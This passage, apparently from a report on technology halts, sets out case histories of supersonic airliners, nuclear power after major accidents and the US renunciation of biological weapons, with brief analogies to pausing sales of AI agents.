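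The 747 entered service in January 1970 and became the substitute for supersonic airliners. It took about seven hours to cross the Atlantic, twice as long as Concorde, but most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket. Boeing had expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck to let a freight version load through the nose.

Airlines once held more than 70 options on Concorde. Pan Am and Trans World Airlines gave up theirs on 31 January 1973, before the final overland ban and months before the oil price quadrupled. Pan Am said that Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the wide-body jets, and would need much higher fares. Other airlines followed. Only the British and French state airlines bought the aircraft, and 14 of the 20 built entered airline service.

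Britain and France are the best comparison for separating the effects of backlash from those of cost, because they faced the same costs but less effective opposition. Some British ministers wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but their lawyers warned that France could take them to the International Court of Justice, and both countries carried on. Concorde had no American competitor after 1971, but it still found no willing customer outside Britain and France. The Soviet Union could fly its Tu-144 over its own land without answering to voters, but ended the plane's passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights. The Tu-144 was unreliable, so its failure is weaker evidence about the economics of supersonic flight.

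However, the backlash made the cost problem worse. Governments restricted supersonic flight to the oceans, which reduced the number of routes and therefore the number of aircraft that airlines could use. Concorde cost more than £1 billion to develop. Spread over 14 aircraft, that is more than £70 million each, but spread over 74 it would have been about £14 million. A larger market would also have paid for improved versions, but it would not have removed the gap in fuel use, which rising oil prices made more expensive from late 1973.

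Without political opposition, the supersonic fleet would most likely have been somewhat larger but still have served mainly rich passengers and business travellers. That opposition led the United States to stop in 1971, when it might have gone on to build a few expensive aircraft. Cost kept everyone else from taking the market it left.

Concorde survived for 27 years in this small market, partly because the two governments had written off most of the cost of building it. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. The airlines responded by modifying the fuel tanks and resumed flights in November 2001, but passenger numbers were weak and maintenance was becoming more expensive. Both airlines retired their fleets in 2003. The crash contributed to the retirement, but so did the age of the aircraft.

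### What one vote could withdraw

The American SST was unusually dependent on public money. By March 1971 the government had spent about $860 million on it over seven years, and Boeing was unwilling to replace that funding with its own. The Senate vote on 24 March ended the programme, though if three senators had voted differently, it would have gone to another negotiation with the House. HistoryLink puts the layoffs at 7,500.

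Concorde had the same kind of funding, but a treaty made withdrawal difficult. Britain had doubts about the cost from early on but could not act on them with a single vote. The contrast suggests that the form of the commitment mattered as much as the amount of opposition.

The annual budget also helped the SST's American opponents. The program needed a new majority every year to continue, so opponents could stop it by blocking one bill. To stop a technology that private investors and customers pay for, opponents usually need a majority to pass a new law. AI companies sell agents to businesses and raise capital privately, so Congress can't end the work by cutting a single appropriation.

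### The reversal since 2025

The 1973 rule prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special authorisation, even if nobody on the ground would hear a boom. The FAA limited speed rather than noise because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, though it acknowledged that flights without an audible boom might become possible. Manufacturers could still get permission for test flights, but they had no assurance that airlines could fly a quieter airliner supersonically over land. The rule therefore discouraged some of the work that might have solved the boom problem.

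In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to issue a final noise standard within two years. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), attributed more than 50 years without supersonic flight over land to "outdated and overly restrictive regulations". The FAA missed the first deadline, 3 December 2025, and published its proposal on 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The House had passed a bill with the same aim in March, as Free Times reported in *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), but the Senate had not yet acted on it that summer.

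The proposed rule would replace the 1973 speed limit with a noise limit of 0.11 psf at the surface, about a tenth of the typical boom in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. It would keep most of the protection from booms. Concorde's boom was close to 2 psf, so it still could not legally have flown supersonic over land. The FAA also has to write rules for noise at take-off and landing before airlines can carry passengers, and it aims to finish both sets by mid-2027. Environmental and noise groups have signalled that they will oppose the change, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

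One way to meet the limit is Mach cutoff, in which the boom bends upwards before it reaches the ground because sound travels faster in the warm air near the surface than in the cold air at cruising height. In still, standard air, this happens if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at the ground. That speed is about 340 metres a second, against 295 at cruising height, so the aircraft can reach about 1.15 times the local speed of sound (Mach 1.15). On a 2,500-mile flight, this would save about 70 minutes compared with an ordinary jet at Mach 0.85, while Concorde's speed would have saved more than two and a half hours.

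Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew its small XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. Free Times reports that a flight the following month kept the sonic boom below the proposed limit. In April 2026 the FAA authorised another company, Hermeus, to make test flights above Mach 1 (*Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1*, 2026).

NASA is trying to make supersonic flight quieter. Its X-59, built by Lockheed Martin, is almost 100 feet long, with a thin nose that makes up nearly a third of its length. The shape spreads out the shock waves so that they are less likely to merge, and the engine sits on top to keep its disturbance away from the ground (OKDiario, *NASA’s X-59 is built to make supersonic flight quiet*, 2026). The aircraft first flew in October 2025, nine years after Lockheed won the contract (FlightGlobal, *NASA reveals details of X-59’s first flight, describes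 programme as ‘validation’*, 2025). It first exceeded the speed of sound in June 2026, but booms from an accompanying F-15 drowned out its own sound (AVweb, *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*).

The X-59 had reached Mach 1.53 by September 2026. NASA still had to measure how loud it is and then fly it over towns and ask residents about the noise, which would repeat the Oklahoma City experiment with a much softer sound. No airliner based on the design has a confirmed date, according to El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026). In 2021 United Airlines agreed to buy 15 of Boom's planned airliners if they met its requirements, a commitment much like the options that airlines dropped in 1973.

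The overland ban has lasted 53 years, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since 2003. Since then, manufacturers could have built aircraft for ocean routes, where the ban did not apply, but none brought one into service. This suggests that high costs were a major reason the halt lasted, and that repealing the ban will not be enough to end the halt. If airlines buy quiet supersonic aircraft in large numbers once the new rules take effect, the ban will look more important than it does now.

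## Case history: nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

American electricity companies and government agencies ordered 259 nuclear reactors between 1953 and 1978, and then none for about 30 years. The dates on which buyers placed and cancelled their orders show that the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 does not fully explain this halt, although it is the popular explanation. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* quotes a 2006 magazine article that called the popular explanation "received wisdom" and said the truth was more complicated.

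### Orders fell five years before the accident

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook of US government statistics, gives the figures for each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors with an operating licence at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
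| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 (accident in March) | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |

US reactor orders fell by 90 per cent between 1973 and 1975 and did not recover. Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors ordered after 1973. By the end of 1978, before Three Mile Island, they had made 53 of the 124 cancellations recorded up to 2003, or 43 per cent. Hultman and Koomey (2013) give a similar figure, 40 per cent, for the years 1960 to 2010. Meanwhile, the number of licensed reactors kept growing as utilities finished earlier orders.

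Slower growth in electricity demand was probably the main cause of the collapse. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years, roughly the time it took to plan and build a reactor. After the oil price rose in 1973, growth fell to about 3.5 per cent. A utility planning ten years ahead then needed about 40 per cent more electricity rather than double. Utilities had probably ordered too many reactors already, since at the end of 1974 the country had 55 licensed reactors and another 166 on order.

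Utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributed this to worsening finances and lower demand forecasts. POWER Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* also cites competition from coal and difficulty getting approval from state governments.

The accident may still have affected the 125 reactors that were on order when it happened. Utilities later cancelled 71 of them and finished 51, and the other three were still incomplete in 2003. In the five years before 1979, utilities cancelled 23 per cent of the reactors on order at any point in that period. In the next five years they cancelled 43 per cent. The accident probably contributed to this increase, but so did the very high interest rates of the early 1980s.

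### What failed, and what escaped

After a reactor shuts down and the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, called decay heat. Without cooling, the fuel can melt.

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the reactor core melted. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* attributes the accident to this combination of mechanical failure and human error.

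The containment building at Three Mile Island, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, kept in almost all of the radioactive material. A presidential commission estimated that about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Seven years later, the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, released tens of millions of curies.

On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a safety test at low power with some protective systems switched off. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which the chain reaction could speed up when the cooling water boiled, whereas losing water slows the reaction in an American light-water reactor. Explosions wrecked the reactor building, which had no Western-style containment, and a fire spread radioactive material for about nine days. The fallout contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation, according to Scientific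 American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and that the clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion.

Three Mile Island changed American engineering rules more than Chernobyl did, although it was a far smaller accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, granted no full operating licences in 1979 and only two in 1980. It demanded better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and more proof that builders had followed the safety rules. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes stricter enforcement that lasted until Congress turned against it in the 1990s. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same design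 (RBMKs), and governments promised to warn one another of accidents that might cross borders. Countries also installed faster shutdown systems, according to GZERO Media (2026). Western reactors needed fewer changes because they did not have the RBMK's main faults.

### How a new rule makes a plant more expensive

Construction accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). For electricity from natural gas, fuel accounts for up to 70 per cent. A rule that makes construction more expensive therefore raises the price of nuclear electricity much more than the price of electricity from gas.

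The NRC and its predecessor had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Regulators had good reasons for some of them. Early designers had overlooked earthquakes and tornadoes, and in 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

New rules often applied to plants already half built. Running a pipe through a steel beam costs little extra if engineers plan for it when they design the beam, but if the beam is already in place, workers have to cut and strengthen it or reroute the pipe, which may disturb other finished work. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, such conflicts arose thousands of times, and each time builders had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, wait for an approved drawing and move the crew elsewhere in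 the meantime. In a 1980 study of nuclear construction workers, the average worker lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, eight to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost six to redoing work. Since nobody knew how much work there would be, utilities often agreed to pay contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise.

Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and that by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Utilities borrowed to build the plants and earned nothing from them until they opened. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* calls delay a critical element in the rising cost.

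The effect is easy to calculate for an invented plant. Suppose a utility builds a 1,000-megawatt reactor for $4 billion, or $4,000 per kilowatt, and pays in six equal instalments, one at the end of each year. At 7 per cent interest, it has by then run up a total cost of

(4 ÷ 6) × (1.07⁶ − 1) ÷ 0.07 = $4.77 billion.

If a new rule then kept the finished plant closed for four years, interest at 7% a year would raise the plant's cost from $4.77 billion to $6.25 billion, even though the utility had built nothing more. If the utility also spent $250 million a year on alterations and staff while it waited, the total would reach $7.36 billion with interest.

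| Case | Construction ($bn) | Interest ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Building cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4.00 | 0.77 | 4.77 | 4.9 cents |
| Four years late, no extra work | 4.00 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 6.4 cents |
| Four years late, with alterations | 5.00 | 2.36 | 7.36 | 7.5 cents |

The last column assumes that the utility repays the total over 30 years at the same interest rate and that the reactor produces 90 per cent of its maximum output. The alterations add 25 per cent to the construction bill, but together with the delay they raise the total by 54 per cent. The same four-year delay would have cost the utility very little if it had come before construction began. Delay therefore does the most damage to technologies whose builders must spend heavily before they can sell anything. AI companies also spend heavily in advance, but they can sell their current agents while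 they wait for permission to release new ones.

### The dispute over construction costs

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the construction costs they had collected for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all the reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, summarised the results in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The summary says that American costs rose unusually fast while South Korean costs fell continuously, and concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

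The study's American figures don't support blaming Three Mile Island for most of the increase. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they include 48 reactors whose construction began between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the accident. Costs rose by 190 per cent across that group. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), a study of seven countries, also dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s.

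Lovering and her co-authors measured "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, as if a plant were built in one night. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that this leaves out much of what investors pay. They calculated that the French programme cost €106 billion, not the €73 billion given in the study. The study had not counted €23 billion of interest, and its source had omitted €10 billion of engineering and other costs. They also pointed out that South Korea's figures came from the company that builds the reactors and had not been independently audited. In their view, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost all the other countries.

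The critics had a stake in the argument, since Lovering and her co-authors had challenged their earlier studies, but they are right that the costs should include interest. American building times roughly tripled, so leaving interest out distorts the trend. The South Korean case remains the best evidence that costs do not inherently rise, but its figures need an audit before anyone can rely on it heavily.

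Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked for the causes of the American increase. They first calculated a learning rate for 107 plants, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. For most manufactured goods it is positive. For American reactors it was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Repeating a design did not lower costs either, as the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs they examined.

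They then divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. Workers also installed much less steel and concrete per hour, and the rate fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. That drop is some of the best evidence that the accident itself raised costs.

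Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and related interruptions, and another 30 per cent to changes in design and procedure, some of which also had safety aims. The Institute for Progress applies the 30 per cent figure for safety inspections and interruptions to whole plants between 1976 and 1988, which goes beyond what the researchers calculated. The containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant.

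These detailed figures begin in 1976, too late to explain why orders collapsed in 1975. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that found that regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent. Utilities therefore faced rising costs and falling demand at about the same time.

Protest may have raised costs too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants (2020)* found that nuclear plants cost more in American states with more environmentalist politics, while coal plants did not. This makes some other explanations less likely. Higher wages in those states, for example, would have raised the cost of coal plants as well.

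### Four European responses to Chernobyl

Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, but governments there reacted in very different ways. The Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and its neighbours, notes that countries closer to the plant seem less affected by the memory of the disaster.

| Country | Approximate nuclear share of electricity in 1986 | Response to Chernobyl | Later history |
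|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70% | Kept its reactors and finished those under construction | Still gets most of its electricity from them |
| Sweden | 50% | Kept an existing plan to close all reactors by 2010 | Closed six of 12 and dropped the deadline |
| West Germany | 30% | Finished its last reactors but ordered no more | Closed the last three in 2023 |
| Italy | Less than 5% | Closed all its reactors by 1990 | Voted against nuclear power again in 2011 |

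France had little coal, oil or gas of its own. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government had the state electricity company build a long series of similar reactors. By 1986 these supplied most of the country's electricity, so France could not have closed them without finding a replacement. The main parties supported the programme, and opponents had no referendum or annual funding vote they could use to stop it.

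Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, prompted by Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power, and parliament then set a deadline of 2010. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, used differences in Chernobyl fallout between Swedish municipalities as a natural experiment to test whether an accident changes votes. After adjusting for earlier opinions on nuclear power, Mehic found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. But Sweden still depended on its reactors for half of its electricity. Governments closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005, and parliament allowed replacements in 2010. Owners later closed four more, mainly because the reactors were losing money.

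Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987. The questions covered narrow matters such as payments to towns that accepted a plant and the government's power to override local councils. About four-fifths of voters took the anti-nuclear side, and the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole. Italy could easily replace the reactors because they produced so little of its electricity, and it could import power or burn oil and gas instead.

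West Germany had a strong protest movement before Chernobyl, and the Greens had held seats in the national parliament since 1983. Within months of the accident, the Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a policy of abandoning nuclear power within ten years. The two parties governed together from 1998 and passed a phase-out law in 2002. The phase-out was easier because Germany had coal to burn instead, though this added to air pollution.

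In all four countries, the response depended partly on the share of electricity at stake, the substitutes available, and the means opponents had to turn fear into a decision. Italians got a quick decision through a referendum, while proportional representation let the German Greens build influence over 16 years before they could use it.

Ukraine kept using nuclear power after Chernobyl, although it had the strongest reason to give it up. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes mass anti-nuclear protests in 1989 that also opposed Soviet rule. After independence, Ukrainians faced an economic crisis and needed the electricity. The last undamaged reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000, and by the time of the article nuclear power supplied more than half of the country's electricity.

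### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's emergency generators. The cooling pumps lost power, and decay heat melted the cores of three reactors that had shut down correctly. By most estimates they released a tenth to a fifth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl.

Japan had shut all its reactors by May 2012 and later restarted only some of them. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors a few months before the Fukushima accident. It reversed course within days, shut the oldest reactors and had parliament set a final deadline of 2022, which a later government extended to April 2023. In June 2011 about 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build reactors again. China and Canada continued their programmes,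 though the Cato Institute notes that China later missed its 2020 target.

Japan is the clearest case of an accident causing a halt, because its reactors were running profitably the day before the Fukushima accident. In Germany, the accident restored a phase-out that already had wide support. Both outcomes were costly. Makarin and colleagues cite a study that estimated the social cost of Germany's post-Fukushima closures at three to eight billion euros a year, largely due to pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power.

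### Restarting Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident did not damage Unit 1, the other reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner restarted it in 1985 and closed it in September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034, according to Physics Today. The National's *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026) says the economics of nuclear power forced the closure. Cheap natural gas was a main reason American reactors were closing in those years.

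In September 2024 the present owner, Constellation Energy, signed a 20-year contract to sell the reactor's electricity to Microsoft. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*, a page that uses the plant's new name, gives its output as 835 megawatts and says Constellation wants to run it until at least 2054. Microsoft needs the electricity for data centres, so the growth of AI has helped revive nuclear power.

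Regulators have moved quickly. In June 2026 the federal energy commission let Constellation transfer grid-connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In July the NRC allowed the company to store new fuel on the site. Eric Epstein, who lives nearby and directs a local safety group, told The National that nobody would buy fuel unless they were sure of getting a licence. The NRC denied that it had already decided whether to grant one. On 28 September it published a finding that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation still needed the NRC's approval for the restart itself, which the company hopes to complete in 2027.

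Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, counts three closed American plants that are being restarted, including Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of having ten large new reactors under construction by 2030.

Restarting a reactor is much easier than building one. In 2024, Constellation estimated that restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1 would cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. The last two reactors built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $11,000 per kilowatt, over twice the original projection. Utilities in South Carolina spent about $9 billion on two similar reactors before abandoning them unfinished in 2017. A few restarts therefore don't prove that utilities will order many new reactors.

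The restarts suggest that a halt is easier to reverse when the equipment survives. Unit 1 could return because nobody had dismantled it and a customer was willing to pay a fixed price for its output. Germany is demolishing its closed plants, so a change of policy there would not bring them back. AI is closer to Unit 1, because a company that stops selling an agent still has the trained model and could sell it again as soon as the law or the market allowed.

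### How much the accidents explain

Recent papers disagree about which accident stopped the growth of the American reactor fleet. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it was Three Mile Island. Makarin and colleagues say that the number of American reactors kept growing after Three Mile Island and fully stopped growing after Chernobyl. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also says that Chernobyl ended construction in the United States. But by the time of Chernobyl in 1986, American utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978, and the reactors they opened after 1986 were the last of those ordered by 1973. The number of reactors with an operating licence rose from 96 at the end of 1985 to 112 in 1990.

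Makarin and colleagues also compared countries. They took the 34 that have ever built a nuclear plant, divided them by how democratic they were in 1985, and measured the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors. Their basic equation is

yᵢₜ = β × Postₜ + ΓXᵢₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ,

where y is the change in country i in year t, and Post is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before. X stands for other influences such as income, γ for lasting differences between countries, and ε for everything else. The coefficient β therefore measures how much lower or higher growth was after the accident.

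| Group | Basic estimate | Allowing for income | Allowing for each country's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The average democracy thus added about one fewer reactor a year after Chernobyl, while other countries slowed much less or not at all. This fits the histories of Italy and Germany, where voters and parties could act on their fear. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), also found a larger slowdown in countries with large fossil fuel reserves, which fits Germany's reliance on coal.

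However, β also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1986. France was reaching the end of its building programme, and the United States had run out of orders to complete. Both count as democracies, and together they had 133 of the 363 reactors operating in 1985. There is also no unaffected group for comparison, because news of the accident reached every country. A study of new orders and cancellations would date the effect more accurately, because changes in the number of working reactors largely reflect decisions made about ten years earlier.

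The evidence on politics does not have this weakness. Makarin and colleagues found that members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Accidents gave the industry's competitors an effective argument. Even so, the British government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, less than a year after Chernobyl.

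US reactor orders give a rough estimate of Three Mile Island's effect. If utilities had kept cancelling at the earlier rate of 23 per cent over five years, they would have cancelled about 28 reactors between 1979 and 1983 instead of 54. The difference of 26 is nearly a quarter of the largest fleet the country ever had. It probably overstates the accident's effect, since interest rates also drove cancellations, though it leaves out any later orders that utilities might have placed without the accident. Those orders would have required faster growth in demand or cheaper reactors, and American utilities had neither in the 1980s.

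## Case history: the renunciation of biological weapons

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or poisons made by living things to make people, animals or crops ill. The United States started developing them during the Second World War, and on 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that it would give them up. No treaty required this, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries own them, and the United States had never ratified it. Governments were the only buyers, so there were no private customers or lenders to help stop the weapons, as there were for reactors and supersonic airliners.

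### What the United States could do by 1969

Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had made weapons from anthrax, tularaemia, Q fever and other diseases. Declassified documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that the stocks included more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Army also stored tens of tonnes of a fungus that kills wheat.

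American scientists ran field tests of biological weapons before the renunciation. In the Utah desert they blew Q fever over vaccinated Seventh-day Adventist soldiers who had volunteered. In the New York subway they dropped light bulbs filled with a stand-in for a real agent to see how the agent would spread. The largest trials took place over the Pacific. In 1968, a jet sprayed a bacterial toxin near Eniwetok Atoll, and the testers calculated that one such weapon could make about 30 per cent of unprotected people ill across 2,400 square kilometres. J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had headed the programme, argued in 1964 that spraying brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

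### Why Nixon ended the programme

The decision began on 30 April 1969, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Laird wanted the review because he expected public criticism of the weapons to grow. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group finished it, as *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 10 November. The review's options ranged from keeping a lethal arsenal to doing only defensive research. By then the State Department and Laird favoured the defensive option, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep more of the programme.

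The review's military case against lethal agents was that nobody could be sure of controlling the area they affected, and that the United States did not need them to deter a biological attack. Infection is also slow, so soldiers who breathe in anthrax can usually still fight the next day, and the battle may be over by the time they fall ill. Wind can carry the cloud to the wrong people, and sunlight can kill the bacteria. These doubts are compatible with the results from the Pacific, because a weapon that is very good at killing people in a city may still be poor at stopping a tank regiment.

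The United States already had nuclear weapons for killing people in cities. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em". Britain had similarly let its offensive biological weapons programme lapse in the late 1950s, after acquiring nuclear weapons.

American planners also had reason to worry about the spread of biological weapons, which are cheap compared with nuclear weapons and might let a poor country threaten a rich one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, finds it plausible that officials feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon renounced the weapons partly to persuade other governments that they had little military use, although the secret trials had shown how many people they could kill. If so, his public warning of "massive,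 unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" worked against that aim, since it could have made the weapons sound more attractive to a weak state.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, pressed the same concern about cheap weapons and gave Kissinger studies of their high risk and limited use. In the summer of 1969, the president's science advisers recommended that he renounce the weapons and destroy the stocks. In October one of them, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to publicize such a decision widely to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". It is hard to say how much difference the scientists made, because Laird had asked for the review himself and reached a similar conclusion.

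The best-known protests concerned chemical agents rather than biological ones. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, after an aircraft testing the nerve agent VX released some of it too high. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also drew criticism at home and abroad. Comparing what Nixon gave up with what he kept helps to separate the effect of protest from that of military judgement.

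| Weapon | Main public objection | Value to American commanders | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living agents such as anthrax | Secret research on germ warfare | Doubtful | Gave up all use and ordered the stocks destroyed |
| Toxins | Nixon's first announcement left them out | The Joint Chiefs wanted to develop only one further | Gave them up in February 1970 |
| Nerve agents and other lethal chemicals | Sheep deaths, and the transport of old weapons | Needed to answer a Soviet chemical attack in kind | Gave up first use but kept the stocks |
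| Tear gas and herbicides | Use in Vietnam | In regular use | Kept using them |

Nixon kept chemical weapons, which commanders valued, and gave up biological weapons, which they could spare, even though the public was angrier about chemical weapons. Protest better explains the timing, since fear of it led Laird to request a review.

Laird's choice of words may also have helped. The U.S. State Department's list of the official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, records that he insisted officials stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped two programmes together. The first item in the formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the term. Once officials discussed the weapons separately, Nixon could give up biological weapons without seeming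 to promise anything about chemical ones.

Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, studied how the administration reached the decision and found that it had both intended and unintended consequences. The motives remain partly uncertain, and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Nixon was pleased with it at the time, however. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it, and thought it would give the liberals among them something to think about.

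### A ban on purposes

In the summer of 1969, Britain proposed a treaty that would ban only biological weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, which would have delayed any agreement for years, but it dropped this demand in March 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Nearly every country now belongs to it.

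Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example with vaccines. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol continued to govern use in war, although members later agreed that the BWC also bans it.

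The drafters had good reasons for writing the ban this way. A vaccine maker has to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against, so a ban on anthrax itself would have stopped work on anthrax vaccines. A list of banned organisms would also have gone out of date. Genetic engineering had barely begun in 1972, but the convention covers whatever it has produced since.

The drawback is that two laboratories can own the same strain, fermentation tanks and freezers while only one of them breaks the law. The BWC has no inspectors to check which one. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any action against itself.

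Nixon's order had the same ambiguity. It limited American work to defence but allowed research on offensive uses where defence required it. A scientist testing whether a mask will stop a new agent, for example, may first have to make the agent. In 1975 Senate investigators also revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had disobeyed the order by keeping a small store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, that could not be justified as defensive.

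### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention the day it opened for signature and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974 the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose stated purpose was to make medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Its scientists worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

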